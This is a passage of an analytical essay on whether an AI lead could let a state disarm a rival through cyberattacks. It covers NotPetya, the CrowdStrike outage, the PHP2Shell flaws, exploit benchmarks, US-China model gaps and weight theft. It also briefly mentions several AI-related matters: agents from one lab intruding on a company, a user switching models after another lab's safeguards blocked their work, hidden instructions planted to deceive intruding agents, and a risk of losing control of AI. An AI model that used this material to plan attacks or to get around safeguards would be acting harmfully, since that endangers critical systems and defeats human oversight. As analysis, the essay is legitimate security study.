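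Observers also disagree about how much control the attackers had. A researcher at the security company ESET concluded that they had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. Microsoft thought the limits on its spread were deliberate, Security MEA reports, because the program had little time to spread before the computer restarted. Both could be right, since a time limit slows the spread but does not confine it to one country. The attackers reached many networks through one break-in but could not choose who was harmed, and NotPetya even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia and later charged six of its military intelligence officers.

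An accident in July 2024 reached far more machines. The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches for intruders on business computers and runs partly in the core of Windows. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows because it supplied 21 values where Falcon expected 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

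The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organizations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 percent.

Nobody had to study those hospitals to disrupt them. Independence is therefore a poor assumption for ordinary business networks. An attacker who took over an update channel like CrowdStrike's could disable many of them at once. AI could help by finding suppliers that are as widely used as CrowdStrike and as poorly secured as M.E.Doc.

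The accident also had limits that would matter to an attacker. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the faulty file did not affect Mac and Linux computers, or Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes. Spare laptops that were switched off would therefore have survived. The file crashed computers in dozens of countries, so an attacker using this route would probably hit its allies and perhaps itself. CrowdStrike also said it would release such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, to catch faulty files early. But an intruder who controlled the release system might be able to skip the stages.

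Both NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure spread through commercial software on ordinary computers. Armed forces also use such software to send email and manage supplies, and losing it would hurt them. But the systems that control a state's most important weapons are probably more like the 50 independent targets. Shared software therefore makes level 3 easier to reach more than it does level 4.

### Predicting and confirming the damage

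CrowdStrike did not foresee that an update to its own Falcon software would crash computers in July 2024, even though it had stress-tested the new type of file in March and sent out four earlier files of that type without trouble. An attacker knows much less about a rival's systems and cannot rehearse on them without risking discovery. The Russian hackers who attacked Kyiv's grid in 2016 did not realize that the equipment reversed network addresses, so their commands went to the wrong addresses.

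Attackers can do some rehearsal on real victims. Before NotPetya, the same hackers sent a smaller malicious program called XData through the M.E.Doc server and infected 134 victims. Zhora, the Ukrainian official, told Maschmeyer that this may have been a test to map the victims' networks. But a rehearsal like that can also warn defenders, if they notice it. Even after this rehearsal, ESET's researcher thinks the hackers did not expect the clean update that M.E.Doc sent its customers in the last days before they activated NotPetya.

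AI could reduce these mistakes. Agents could build copies of a target from stolen settings and test an attack on them thousands of times, which would probably have exposed the reversed addresses. But a copy includes only what the spies collected. If they never learned about a backup radio link, the attack would work in every simulation and still leave the real link running.

After the strike, the attacker has to find out what worked before relying on it. Some of this can be learned from outside. Tully and colleagues scanned the hospitals' internet addresses every three hours and recorded which had stopped responding. A state could scan far more often, and agents could help it interpret the results. But Tully and colleagues could not see whether staff had found a way to carry on, and 57.5 percent of the 1,098 disrupted services were either unrelated to patient care or impossible to identify.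 A network its owner has unplugged looks the same from outside as one an attacker has destroyed, and scans miss systems that were never on the internet.

An attacker might get better information from agents already inside the targets, but shutting down a network can also cut off the agents in it. The attacker would then have to rely on satellites, intercepted conversations and human spies, which may take hours or days to provide information. A commander who needed certainty would have to wait while the victim recovered.

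### The work that stays with people

The attacker has to choose which 50 systems to disable. Network maps help, but the choice depends on how the rival's leaders would behave in a crisis. They may trust an old telephone line more than a new command system, or may have told some officers to act on their own if they lose contact. AI can sort intelligence about this, but it can't make up for a lack of spies.

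Physical access is slow for a similar reason. To get into a network that isn't connected to the internet, an attacker may have to recruit an employee, tamper with a delivery or persuade a contractor to plug in a device. AI could help find likely recruits and write to them convincingly, but people would still have to take the risk, and any of them could be caught or change sides.

The need for permission also limits attackers. The American directive of October 2012 required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. Lawyers must also consider whether an attack on a military network would shut down a hospital connected to it. Lohn's list of 48 features of cyber conflict, taken from earlier work by Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog, includes "insufficient and competing authorities" and "difficult command and control". Intelligence agencies may object too, since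 using a foothold for sabotage usually means losing it as a source of intelligence.

Finally, the strike has to be coordinated with other forces. If bombers arrive after the radar is working again, the cyberattack was wasted. Maschmeyer found no sign that Russia had coordinated either power cut, NotPetya or BadRabbit with its military or diplomatic efforts. The American operations against Iran suggest that good coordination is possible, at least against a weaker state.

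These bottlenecks do not all grow with the number of targets. A president can approve a plan for 500 networks in the same meeting as a plan for 50, so permission may take months without limiting the size of the attack. But each additional target adds to the time needed to recruit insiders and check individual plans. In the earlier example of 1,000 networks, that work is part of the share left to people. AI would help most with checking plans, if commanders trusted it, and least with the decision to start a war, which few leaders would want to hand over.

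### Repair and replacement

The victim starts to recover as soon as the attack begins, and may limit the damage before it spreads. Microsoft's security chief said he had seconds to decide what to do after NotPetya infected a supplier's device in Ukraine. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* reports that the company disconnected the whole country from its network, even though it was the end of its financial year and any interruption was risky. Other operators can work without computers for a while, as the Ukrainian crews did when they closed the circuit breakers by hand, though newer equipment may be harder to run manually.

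Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure took days, although the company had corrected the file within 78 minutes. Tully and colleagues explain that someone needed direct access to each crashed computer to install the repair. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on July 22. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that the number of the company's Windows installations online had returned to more than 97 percent of its pre-failure level by July 24 and about 99 percent by July 29. These figures include machines that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that had recovered.

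The hospitals recovered faster at first. Of those whose downtime Tully and colleagues could measure with address scans, 58 percent recovered within six hours and about 8 percent took more than 48. If 50 networks recovered at the same rate, 29 would be running again within six hours.

Disruption from an attack would probably last longer than the CrowdStrike outage, in which the data survived, the maker supplied a fix and nobody was trying to cause a second crash. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a paper on the same incident, reports that hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by a successful cyberattack stay on them for more than 24 days on average. That figure leaves out attacks that hospitals dealt with more easily, but it is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. Agents that stayed inside the victim's networks and damaged each repaired system again might prolong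 the disruption further.

If bombers need a radar down for only a few minutes, no repair crew can restore it in time to stop them. But an attacker who wants to prevent any retaliation has to keep every important network down until its other forces have finished, because the victim can use whichever one comes back first. Breaking equipment would keep networks down longest, but it also requires the most study of each site. A faulty update can reach millions of machines in an hour, but technicians can undo most of the harm within days.

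## Would defenders gain as much from AI as attackers?

Removing flaws from software before an attack is cheaper than rebuilding a network afterwards. AI can help with this too, since a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the company that wrote the software. AI agents can also watch a network for intruders day and night. If defenders gained as much from AI as attackers, a lead in AI would probably be worth less to a state planning a disarming strike, though how much less would depend on which state's defenders gained.

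### Which attacker, and which defender?

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and international security at Cornell University, thought sweeping claims about the offense-defense balance in cyberspace were misguided. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), she defined the balance for two particular adversaries as the value of an attack to one, minus its cost, compared with the value of the defense to the other, minus its cost. The costs depend mostly on how well each organization manages complicated technology, so the same software can be easy for one owner to defend and hard for another. In her view, attackers had succeeded so often mainly because defenders managed their systems badly and attackers usually had simpler goals.

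Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, and she estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she also thought each side valued the outcome at roughly a hundred times what it had spent, so the expense probably had little influence on either side's decisions. A government that believed it could disarm a nuclear rival would presumably care even less about the expense. To deter such an attack, better defense would have to make it likely to fail, because making it more expensive would not deter it much.

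On this definition, AI can shift the balance in opposite directions for different pairs of attacker and defender. It might make an American attack on China easier and a Chinese attack on the United States harder, or the reverse.

### When both sides search harder

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their examples is the search for software vulnerabilities, which AI makes faster for everyone.

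A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a program has n flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one in time with probability d. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has not fixed. If the searches are independent, the chance P that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

$$P = 1 - [1 - a(1-d)]^n$$

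The table gives the results for a program with 20 flaws when both sides are equally good at searching.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When neither side finds many software flaws, the attacker usually has none to use. As both improve, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, and few remain for anyone else. AI should move both sides through these stages, but nobody knows which stage they are in now, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in any large program.

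The low figures at the bottom hold only if the defender fixes the flaws it finds. If both sides find 99 percent of the flaws but only 90 percent of the defender's fixes reach the machine in time, the attacker's chance rises from 18 percent to 90 percent. A country that found every flaw but installed fixes slowly would never get the later benefit.

If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so assuming that their searches are independent probably overstates the attacker's prospects. An attacker with a better model would find some flaws that the defender's model cannot.

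### The Automation Gap

Maschmeyer (2026) expects defenders to gain more for a different reason. He thinks AI is much better at detection, which defenders need, than at deception, which attackers need. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, he calls this difference the "Automation Gap", a theory he sets out at length in the journal *International Security*.

Maschmeyer divides an attack into finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit, manipulating the system and producing the effect. He argues that AI helps a great deal with finding vulnerabilities but less with each later step. Language models tend to reproduce patterns from their training data, while a good deception has to be original. They also invent things and behave unpredictably, which gives an operation more ways to fail. They are better suited to detecting attacks, and usually improve with more data. Large organizations have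 the most data and often the most to lose, so Maschmeyer expects AI to favor defenders most where the stakes are highest. Criminals who attack small businesses would gain a lot from AI, and states that attack well-defended targets would gain least.

Some of the evidence supports this. In June 2025, an AI system called Xbow became the top-ranked hacker on HackerOne, a site where people report flaws for rewards, largely by submitting close to 1,000 reports, many of fairly basic flaws. The theft from the Mexican government with Claude's help was also less exceptional than it sounded, because a group of human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much data from the same government a month earlier. On the defending side, Hugging Face used AI agents to catch OpenAI's agents.

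The argument about data is less convincing for the networks that matter most in a disarming strike. A nuclear command system, for example, may be small, and its defenders have probably seen few real intrusions that a model could learn from. But unusual activity should be easier to notice on a network where little changes.

Maschmeyer says his predictions hold only under three conditions. Attackers and defenders must both keep adopting AI. Organizations must learn about flaws sooner and also install the fixes. And AI must keep developing along its present lines, because he thinks the weaknesses he describes are built into large language models and might not exist in other designs.

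The condition about adoption would not hold if one state had a very large lead in AI, since its rival's defenders would be working with much weaker tools. Maschmeyer expects such gaps to close as victims learn from the attacks. In his later essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he predicts that attackers will have a short period of opportunity before defenders gain a lasting advantage, which resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. This pattern may be reassuring about espionage over decades, but one short period would be enough for a state to attempt a disarming strike.

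### Can models write exploits?

Maschmeyer's theory, published in April 2026, was a fair description of the previous year's models. In July 2025 the security company Forescout reported that it had tested 50 models on finding flaws and writing exploits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*, 93 percent failed the harder of two exploit-writing tasks, and the rest needed a lot of guidance.

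Newer models are much better at exploiting software flaws. In May 2026, the security company Bugcrowd and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University launched ExploitBench, which tests how far models can get in exploiting known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports that Mythos reached the highest level, running code of its choice, on 21 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. People gave Mythos occasional hints, and David Brumley of Bugcrowd warned that the result might not carry over to other kinds of software. But Chrome is a hard target that experts have examined for years, and Brumley said Mythos had found ways to exploit flaws that top human hackers had missed.

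Like the Zero Energy results, this counts against Maschmeyer's claim that models are of limited use for writing original exploits. It doesn't test his claim about deception, because an original exploit can still set off an alarm.

Defenders can use deception too. Maschmeyer suggests building systems that mislead intruding agents, waste their computing time on pointless tasks, or plant hidden instructions for them to follow. An agent fooled by a fake control system might report success to a commander who then relied on that report. Defenders' own agents would be vulnerable to the same tricks.

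### Which advantages would AI change?

Lohn lists 44 ways in which he expects AI to affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all, because AI will strengthen some of each side's advantages and weaken or not affect others. For example, he lists the time attacks take as an advantage for defenders, which faster agents directly erode. He also lists defenders' ability to observe their own networks, which becomes more useful when agents can read every log. He treats his assessments as preliminary, and considers separately how capable AI becomes and how tightly its owners can control access to it.

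CNAS thinks AI has so far helped defenders more, but warned in September 2025 that this could change in three ways. The best models might become too expensive for defenders to run across all their systems, while attackers could concentrate on one part. AI might automate whole attacks, making them too fast for people to respond to. And AI might remain unreliable, which would hurt defenders more because they have to keep their systems running, while many attackers do not mind some accidental damage.

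The warning about cost looks weaker after Zero Energy, where a successful attack by the newest model cost a median of $168. At that price, a company could afford to attack a copy of its own network every week, though fixing everything the attacks revealed would cost much more.

The warning that defenders need reliability more than attackers do looks stronger. After the NSA's internal network failed for days in November 2026, the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from coming back up, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*. Every fix changes a working system, so a careful owner tests the fix first, and the flaw stays open during the test. But only an attacker with limited aims can tolerate an agent that fails or hits the wrong target, and a state that wanted to disarm a rival would need reliability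 too.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before the model was widely available. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them. Firefox normally updates itself, so its users had little to do. This is close to the best case for defense, because the same organization found the flaws, wrote the fixes and could deliver them to most of the affected machines.

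Most software has no such owner. The work is also growing quickly. IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, counted more than 17,000 new flaws a month in the US National Vulnerability Database in October and November 2026, up from an average of about 4,000 a month in 2025. Somebody has to sort the trivial ones from the rest.

Attackers are also getting faster. Google's incident response team estimates that criminals start exploiting a new vulnerability, on average, seven days before the fix comes out, according to an article by the journalist Chang Che in ChinaTalk. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could make this average much earlier, and it presumably leaves out flaws that nobody ever exploited. Even so, installing each fix on the day of its release would be too late for some victims.

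Releasing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, and then attack servers whose owners have not yet updated them. AI makes that comparison quicker.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest test so far of whether defenders can keep up involved PHP, the programming language used by nearly 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. When PHP runs out of memory during a request, it jumps to its cleanup routine, which uses half-written data without checking it. An attacker who forces this failure at exactly the right moment can take control of the program.

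PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). They had not seen it as urgent and had trouble finding a fix that would not break other people's extensions. The foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The problem became urgent when researchers used AI to show that attackers could exploit it. Researchers at the security company Calif built working exploits in early August, using OpenAI's models and a good deal of human expertise. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, and OpenAI then found the flaws independently. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) quotes a statement from Wiz that an exploit had previously been at the edge of what human researchers could manage. Wiz and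 OpenAI both benefit from such claims, but nobody treated the flaw as urgent for two years, which supports this one.

The researchers told PHP's developers in private, which should have given defenders a head start of more than two months, but they lost part of it. On October 17, four days before the fixes came out, Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on one of the decoy servers it runs to attract attackers. It does not know how the attacker had learned of them. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that on the last day, the flaws' identification numbers leaked and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit at work. By the time the fixes came out, tools named after the flaws were running from more than 100 internet addresses.

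Some defenders also acted before the release. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking attacks several hours earlier. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

The mass break-in that many expected had not happened by October 26, even though attackers had made millions of attempts. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* quotes a threat analyst saying that reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was not happening for now. The layout of a server's memory depends on its version of PHP, its extensions and the application it runs, so an exploit that works on one server rarely works on the next, and attackers had to treat many of the millions of vulnerable servers as separate targets. There may be an exception, since SC Media also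 reports that the security company Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked against standard configurations.

The first confirmed victims were 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, nearly all of them Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. Dream, the security company that found the intrusions, blamed Chinese attackers and said they could go from first connection to lasting control in under 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) adds that Dream saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

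The need to adapt the exploit protected many servers, but the best models may soon remove that protection. Hacktron, a security company that works with OpenAI, gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated server running the software behind Wikipedia. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three, all open-weight Chinese models, failed, one after more than 20 hours. The test covered one exploit and one target, so the exact times mean little. But if the gap between the models is real, a state with the best ones could have attacked thousands of different PHP servers during the week when most attackers were failing.

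### Did the United States patch faster than China?

Che reported that a week after the release, owners in the United States had patched over a quarter of the roughly 14 million services exposed to the flaws, while those in China had patched only 4 percent. He took both figures from Censys, a company that scans the internet.

The American figure accurately summarizes what Censys counted. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) gives 3.2 million patched and 10.3 million vulnerable US services just under a week after the release, or about 24 percent patched. By October 30, 9.1 million were still vulnerable, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Chinese figure is harder to check, partly because Censys keeps updating its public *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* and the numbers for a given day soon disappear.

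Even an accurate count would leave much uncertainty about how many servers were safe. Censys relies on the version number that each server reports, and more than 20 million US services reported none. The share of US services with the fix could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if none of those had it, to about 69 percent, if all did. Some makers of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, also add fixes without changing the version number, so a patched server can look vulnerable.

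The age of the software matters too. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026), about 24 million of the roughly 43 million services worldwide that revealed their version ran PHP 8.1 or older, which had no official new release. On the newest branch, nearly 75 percent of services had the fix within a week. IPinfo found that only 2.8 percent of the sites on old versions had moved to a fixed one after two weeks. If most Chinese servers ran old versions, a figure near 4 percent would be weak evidence of how quickly Chinese owners respond to warnings.

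How quickly a server is patched may depend most on who runs it. IPinfo followed 87,865 sites on supported versions of PHP that did not yet have the fix on October 22. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96 percent of sites had the fix two days after the release. On four cloud services where customers must install updates themselves, 13 percent had it after two days and only 23 percent after two weeks. That difference is larger than the one between the United States and China, and all the servers had the same flaw and the same fix available. A country with more managed hosting would therefore appear to patch much faster, even if its individual owners were no more careful.

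Che attributes the gap to politics. The American system for handling flaws grew out of voluntary deals between hackers and companies, and the companies can pay millions of dollars for a serious flaw. The top Chinese bounty programs, such as Tencent's, pay no more than $15,000. A 2021 law requires companies in China to report a flaw to a ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, and researchers at the Atlantic Council found that the reports go into a database that China's spy agency can see. Che doubts that such a centralized system can get millions of ordinary technicians to act.

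His account may explain why fewer people report flaws in China, but that did not delay the PHP fix, which its developers released to everyone at the same time. Central pressure can also work quickly. IPinfo found that when Google announced its Chrome browser would stop trusting a certificate that many American universities relied on, the share of university addresses still using it fell from 88 percent to 9 percent in a week. A government that ordered its hosting companies to patch by Friday might do better than one that left the decision to each owner.

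The 4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that China would be slower to repair its networks in a conflict. Most of these servers run ordinary websites, whose loss would not stop a state from fighting, and armed forces keep their patching records secret. The attacks on Palo Alto's firewalls are more relevant because such devices often control access to more important networks. Few of their owners would have thought of them as running PHP.

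### A gain that one state keeps to itself

AI could favor defense in general and still leave one state far ahead of another. In the example of a program with 20 flaws, suppose each state uses its own software, and the leading state's AI finds 99 percent of the flaws in any program while its rival's finds 10 percent. The leader is almost certain to find a usable flaw in the rival's software, while the rival has about a 2 percent chance of finding one in the leader's. If both states had the better AI, each would have an 18 percent chance against the other, so both would be fairly safe. The rival is nearly defenseless because only the leader has it.

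If the two states used the same software, the leader's published fixes would protect the rival only if it installed nearly all of them in time. If it installed 90 percent of them, the leader would still have a 90 percent chance of finding a way in.

Control over access could keep such a gap open for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic vet people who want to use their best models for hacking, including many defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work, so the company switched to Chinese open-weight models. Maschmeyer presents this as ironic, but it also illustrates what defenders in a rival state would face if the leading state's government decided who could use the best tools.

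Those defenders might not be helpless. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of Hacktron, found that open-weight models were close behind the best models at finding known flaws in a small web application. In the company's PHP test, they were far behind at making an exploit work. If both results held more widely, a state with second-rate AI would be better at defending itself than at attacking, and the leader's advantage would be smaller than its ability to write exploits suggests.

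But defenders also need to know which flaws an attacker could use. PHP's developers knew about the flaw for two years and did not fix it because it did not look usable. A state whose models could find flaws but not exploit them might repeat this mistake many times, or have to treat all 17,000 new flaws a month as urgent.

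## How long would one state's lead last?

In the earlier example of 1,000 networks, 100 experts needed a year to prepare the attacks when AI agents did 90 percent of the work. If the attacker's lead in AI lasted six months, its rival would have equally good AI halfway through the preparations. In published tests, the best Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the best American ones, so the lead could easily end before the attacks were ready.

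### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most of the figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the world's best model by an average of four months, measured each day back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's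 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, further behind, at about eight months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. It matched models four months older on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI (2026) also found it similar to a model from February in hacking ability and to one from the previous December in general ability.

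Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In October it trailed the closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives a US government estimate of about four months.

| Source of estimate | Trailing model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
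| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The lag varies a lot by task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, did not run code of its choice on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. It did finish The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Chinese models do better at finding flaws. In a November test described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws that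 an Israeli security company had planted in web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models.

One result suggests that the gap in writing exploits may also be closing. Anthropic said in September that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for its own restricted Mythos model, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger of a competitor's open model, but it was also admitting that its own model was barely ahead. Irregular's tests suggest a wider gap. GLM-5.3 solved 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had solved 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

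How much a lead of a few months is worth depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every d months, a lead of L months lets them complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

$$R = 2^{L/d}$$

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means that the leading state's agents can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rivals' agents can. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated both the lag and the doubling time at 5.7 months, which gives a factor of two. Agents that can handle tasks twice as long would help an attacker, but that alone would hardly disarm a great power. However, the ExploitBench results are a reason not to rely too much on this average, since a model a few months behind may be unable to do an essential step at all.

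All these figures cover models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones. If an American company used a model internally for three months before anyone else saw it, the true lead would be three months longer than the public one. But a Chinese company might be doing the same, and a government that trained a model for hacking would have good reason to hide it.

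### How a rival catches up

The quickest way to catch up is to steal the leader's model. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are computer files, and whoever copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from doing this. They refer to a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They say that observers generally place the companies at level two or three, and that quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four or five within a few months.

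A state that stole the leading state's model would still need enough chips to run it and people who could improve it, and would fall behind again once the leader trained a better one. But even a single theft could spoil a planned strike, because a target that had the stolen model could run it on its own software to find and fix many of the flaws the attacker was counting on.

A company can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers, collected through ordinary paid access. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a model made by Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. Distillation could explain those results if Anthropic's safeguards had refused most requests for exploits, leaving Moonshot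 with few good examples to learn from. But a company that had never distilled a model could get the same results if it had given little attention to hacking.

Much of the knowledge spreads openly. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and anyone can study an open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the argument, from a leaked 2023 Google memo, that AI laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop competitors from overtaking them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, the leader needs more resources for each advance than a follower needs to repeat it.

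### Chips and restricted access

Computing power is much harder to copy than software. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. On those figures, a slightly larger American advantage in computing power would probably add little to the lead. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American chips, so cutting it off from them altogether might add much more.

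Chips also limit how many agents a state can run. Even if China had a model as good as the best American one, the United States could run about 16 times as many copies. This advantage might not matter for breaking into 1,000 networks, given how little the runs against Zero Energy cost. It would matter more for searching all the software a large country uses, or for guarding every network day and night.

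Governments can restrict who uses the best models, in addition to the companies' own vetting. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, even within the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

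An order like that gives the United States a longer lead over countries that rent its models. It does much less to slow China, which trains its own, though it may make distilling American models harder. Chinese companies have also been more willing to share their models. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but it delayed the public release by just two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026).

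*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had progressed so far that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference. That claim was premature, given how badly Kimi K3 did on ExploitBench a month later, but it looked more reasonable by September, when Anthropic published its own comparison with GLM-5.3. SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic had expected many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to 12 months.

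Nobody seems to know how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. None had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that they wanted the largest lead possible.

### Could a few months become a decisive gap?

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. The follower might stay the same number of months behind, but the leader would get much more done in those months.

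Suppose two states follow the same path six months apart, and AI ability, however one measures it, doubles every six months. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower. Now suppose each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, the time needed for n doublings is

$$t_n = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

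With d = 6 and r = 0.8, the leader is twice as capable as the follower after six months. After two years the leader has completed seven doublings and the follower has completed four, so the leader is eight times as capable. Three months later it is 32 times as capable, although the follower is still six months behind.

The example depends on each doubling being faster than the last. If research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up, r is above 1 and a six-month lead is worth less over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this an open question, citing Thorstad's skeptical analysis of the intelligence explosion and a reply by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. The example also leaves out theft, which could erase a 32-fold advantage overnight.

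Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance in AI capability would let whoever made it dominate everyone one step behind. If AI improves in many small steps, a state with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In an intelligence explosion, however, the leader could go from level 15 to level 30 very quickly. They reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

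The greater risk of losing control is a good reason for a government not to want an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to think that one could not produce a decisive lead. The government might still keep control, and a reckless government might accept the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether the leader could dominate the whole world, but a smaller lead might be enough to disarm one rival with a cyber strike.

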